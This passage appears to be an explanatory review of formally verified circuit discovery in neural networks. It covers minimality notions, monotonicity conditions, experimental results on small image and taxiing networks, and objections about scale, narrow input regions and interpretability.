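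This guarantee still depends on the constants used as replacement values. A second guarantee covers a range of replacement values. The circuit receives a fixed example x, and its missing components take the values that the full network computes for another input z, which can vary over a region. The verifier checks that the circuit's output stays within δ of the full network's output at x for every z in the region. Combining both guarantees in one query takes three networks: the circuit, the full network on the same input, and a second copy of the full network to supply the replacement values.

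### How small a circuit can be

A circuit is faithful if it passes the chosen test. The whole network always passes these tests, so a guarantee of faithfulness is informative only if the circuit is small. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four kinds of minimality, shown here for the worked example.

| Kind | Condition on a faithful circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | removing some particular component breaks it | all four units |
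| Locally minimal | removing any one component breaks it | h₀, h₁ and h₂ |
| Subset-minimal | removing any group of components breaks it | h₀ |
| Cardinally minimal | no faithful circuit has fewer components | h₀ |

The unit h₀ is enough by itself because h₁ and h₂ rise together and their effects on the output cancel, leaving only a constant. Removing just one of them breaks the cancellation and causes an error of up to 1.5. A search that removes one unit at a time therefore stops with three units and never finds the one-unit circuit.

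A binary search finds a quasi-minimal circuit using a number of checks that grows logarithmically with the number of components. Trying to remove each component once takes one check per component. Repeating these passes until no more components can be removed gives a locally minimal circuit, but the number of checks can grow quadratically.

A single pass finds a subset-minimal circuit if the test is monotonic, meaning that adding components never breaks a faithful circuit. The test in the worked example is not monotonic, since h₀ passes alone but fails together with h₁. Hadad and colleagues prove that a test of both guarantees is monotonic if the region that supplies the replacement values contains the input region, and if any values that components can take separately can also occur together.

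Units in trained networks will rarely meet the condition on joint values exactly, because they usually share inputs. In the worked example, h₁ can be 3.5 and h₂ can be 1.5, but not for the same x. The experiments on minimality satisfy the condition on regions, but Hadad and colleagues do not report checking the condition on joint values.

The same problem affects their method for finding the smallest circuit. The method searches for blocking sets, which are groups of components from which every faithful circuit must include at least one. The size of the smallest set that includes a member of each known blocking set is a lower bound on the size of a faithful circuit. On a digit network with 34 units, Hadad and colleagues tested groups of up to three units, which took thousands of checks per image. Some circuits from the one-pass search matched the lower bound. But the method identifies a blocking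 set by testing the full network without it, which is valid only if the test is monotonic. In the worked example, it would identify h₀, h₁ and h₂ as three separate blocking sets and give a lower bound of three units.

### Proved and sampled circuits

The main experiments used the one-pass search on four networks, with about 100 circuits for each. Each circuit had to match the network around three images at once. For the classifiers, the tolerance applied to the score of the correct label. The components were single units in the digit network and convolutional filters in the others. A filter is a group of units that apply the same weights at different positions in the image.

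| Network | Components | Change per pixel | Tolerance | Sampled circuits: size | Sampled circuits: robust | Proved circuits: size | Proved circuits: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour images | 72 | 0.015 | 2.0 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| Digits | 34 | 0.01 | 2.0 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 612 s |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 0.001 | 5.0 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 991 s |
| Taxiing | 8 | 0.005 | 0.92 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 180 s |

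The search removes a component only when the verifier proves that this is safe, so all the proved circuits are robust by construction, and their size is more informative than their robustness. On average, they had only about one to three more components than the sampled circuits, which took less than half a second to find.

The low success rates of the sampled circuits depend partly on how strict the test is. On digits, the rate rose from 19% to 73% when the circuit only had to preserve half of the correct label's lead over the runner-up. The rates exclude the 1% to 5% of circuits for which the final check timed out.

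The next table covers replacement values from a continuous region. Each entry for zeros and averages gives the circuit's size and the share of circuits that passed verification.

| Network | Zeros | Averages | Proved circuits: size | Proved circuits: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour images | 65.1, 46.4% | 64.1, 33.3% | 65.6 | 5,409 s |
| Digits | 20.0, 58.0% | 19.2, 55.7% | 17.0 | 715 s |
| Traffic signs | 32.6, 38.0% | 33.4, 40.5% | 34.3 | 2,907 s |
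| Taxiing | 5.8, 57.1% | 5.4, 63.3% | 5.4 | 176 s |

On digits, the proved circuits were smaller than the others, probably because values from similar images disturb the network less than zeros or overall averages do. On colour images, the tolerance was only 0.1, and the circuits kept about 66 of the 72 filters, too many to explain much. The success rates also exclude the 31% of colour-image cases that timed out.

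### Objections and replies

The circuit experiments used small networks, with between 8 and 72 components, while much research on circuits concerns language models. Hadad and colleagues reply that every method with guarantees over continuous regions has this limitation, and that theirs will reach larger networks as verifiers improve. Such improvement is plausible for image classifiers, but they also name transformers among the major remaining challenges for verification. Their method adds to the difficulty because the verifier has to handle two or three networks at once.

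De Palma and colleagues are more cautious about scale. They note that an explanation still takes about an hour per image, even for networks trained to be verifiable, and that these networks are small compared with those in many real applications. They suggest, among other things, developing training methods that make networks easier to explain formally.

Another option is to prove something weaker. A circuit can depend heavily on the examples used to find it. *Certified Circuits* (ICML 2026) runs any existing circuit-finding algorithm on many random subsets of the examples and certifies which components would stay in the circuit if the examples changed slightly. The method needs no verifier and works on ImageNet classifiers, but it does not prove that the circuit matches the network throughout a region.

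The regions are also narrow, and widening them can make the result useless. When Hadad and colleagues raised the permitted change on digits from 0.01 to 0.05 per pixel, the average proved circuit grew from 16 to 29 of the 34 units. VeriX has the same problem. For one image of a 0, a limit of 1% made every pixel irrelevant, while larger limits added progressively more pixels to the explanation. Wu and colleagues suggest showing the results for several limits in one coloured map and letting users choose a limit that suits their application. Hadad and colleagues take most of their limits from earlier verification work, and argue that very small regions give trivial circuits while very large ones include unrealistic inputs. With either approach, a box around an image is still a poor description of the images a network will encounter.

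Even over the right region, a proof that a circuit matches a network may not help anyone understand either of them. A verifier can check whether their outputs agree, but not whether a person understands why. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) points out that the field has no precise notion of a valid interpretation.

The authors mainly try to make the results easier to interpret by making them smaller or more structured. De Palma and colleagues accept that standard explanations can be too large to be meaningful. They argue that the pixels with counterexamples are more informative, and show a digit for which these pixels suggest a recognisable change into another digit. Hadad and colleagues look for minimal circuits, because researchers generally consider smaller circuits easier to interpret.

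Hadad and colleagues also examined a few circuits by hand. For one image of a bird, the proved circuit had four first-layer filters, one of which was missing from the sampled circuit. Of the four, only that filter responded positively in the lower part of the image, where much of an adversarial change was concentrated. They suggest that it may help stabilise the signal there, but describe this kind of analysis as exploratory. A verifier could test the idea if someone first stated it as a precise claim about the filter's output over a region.
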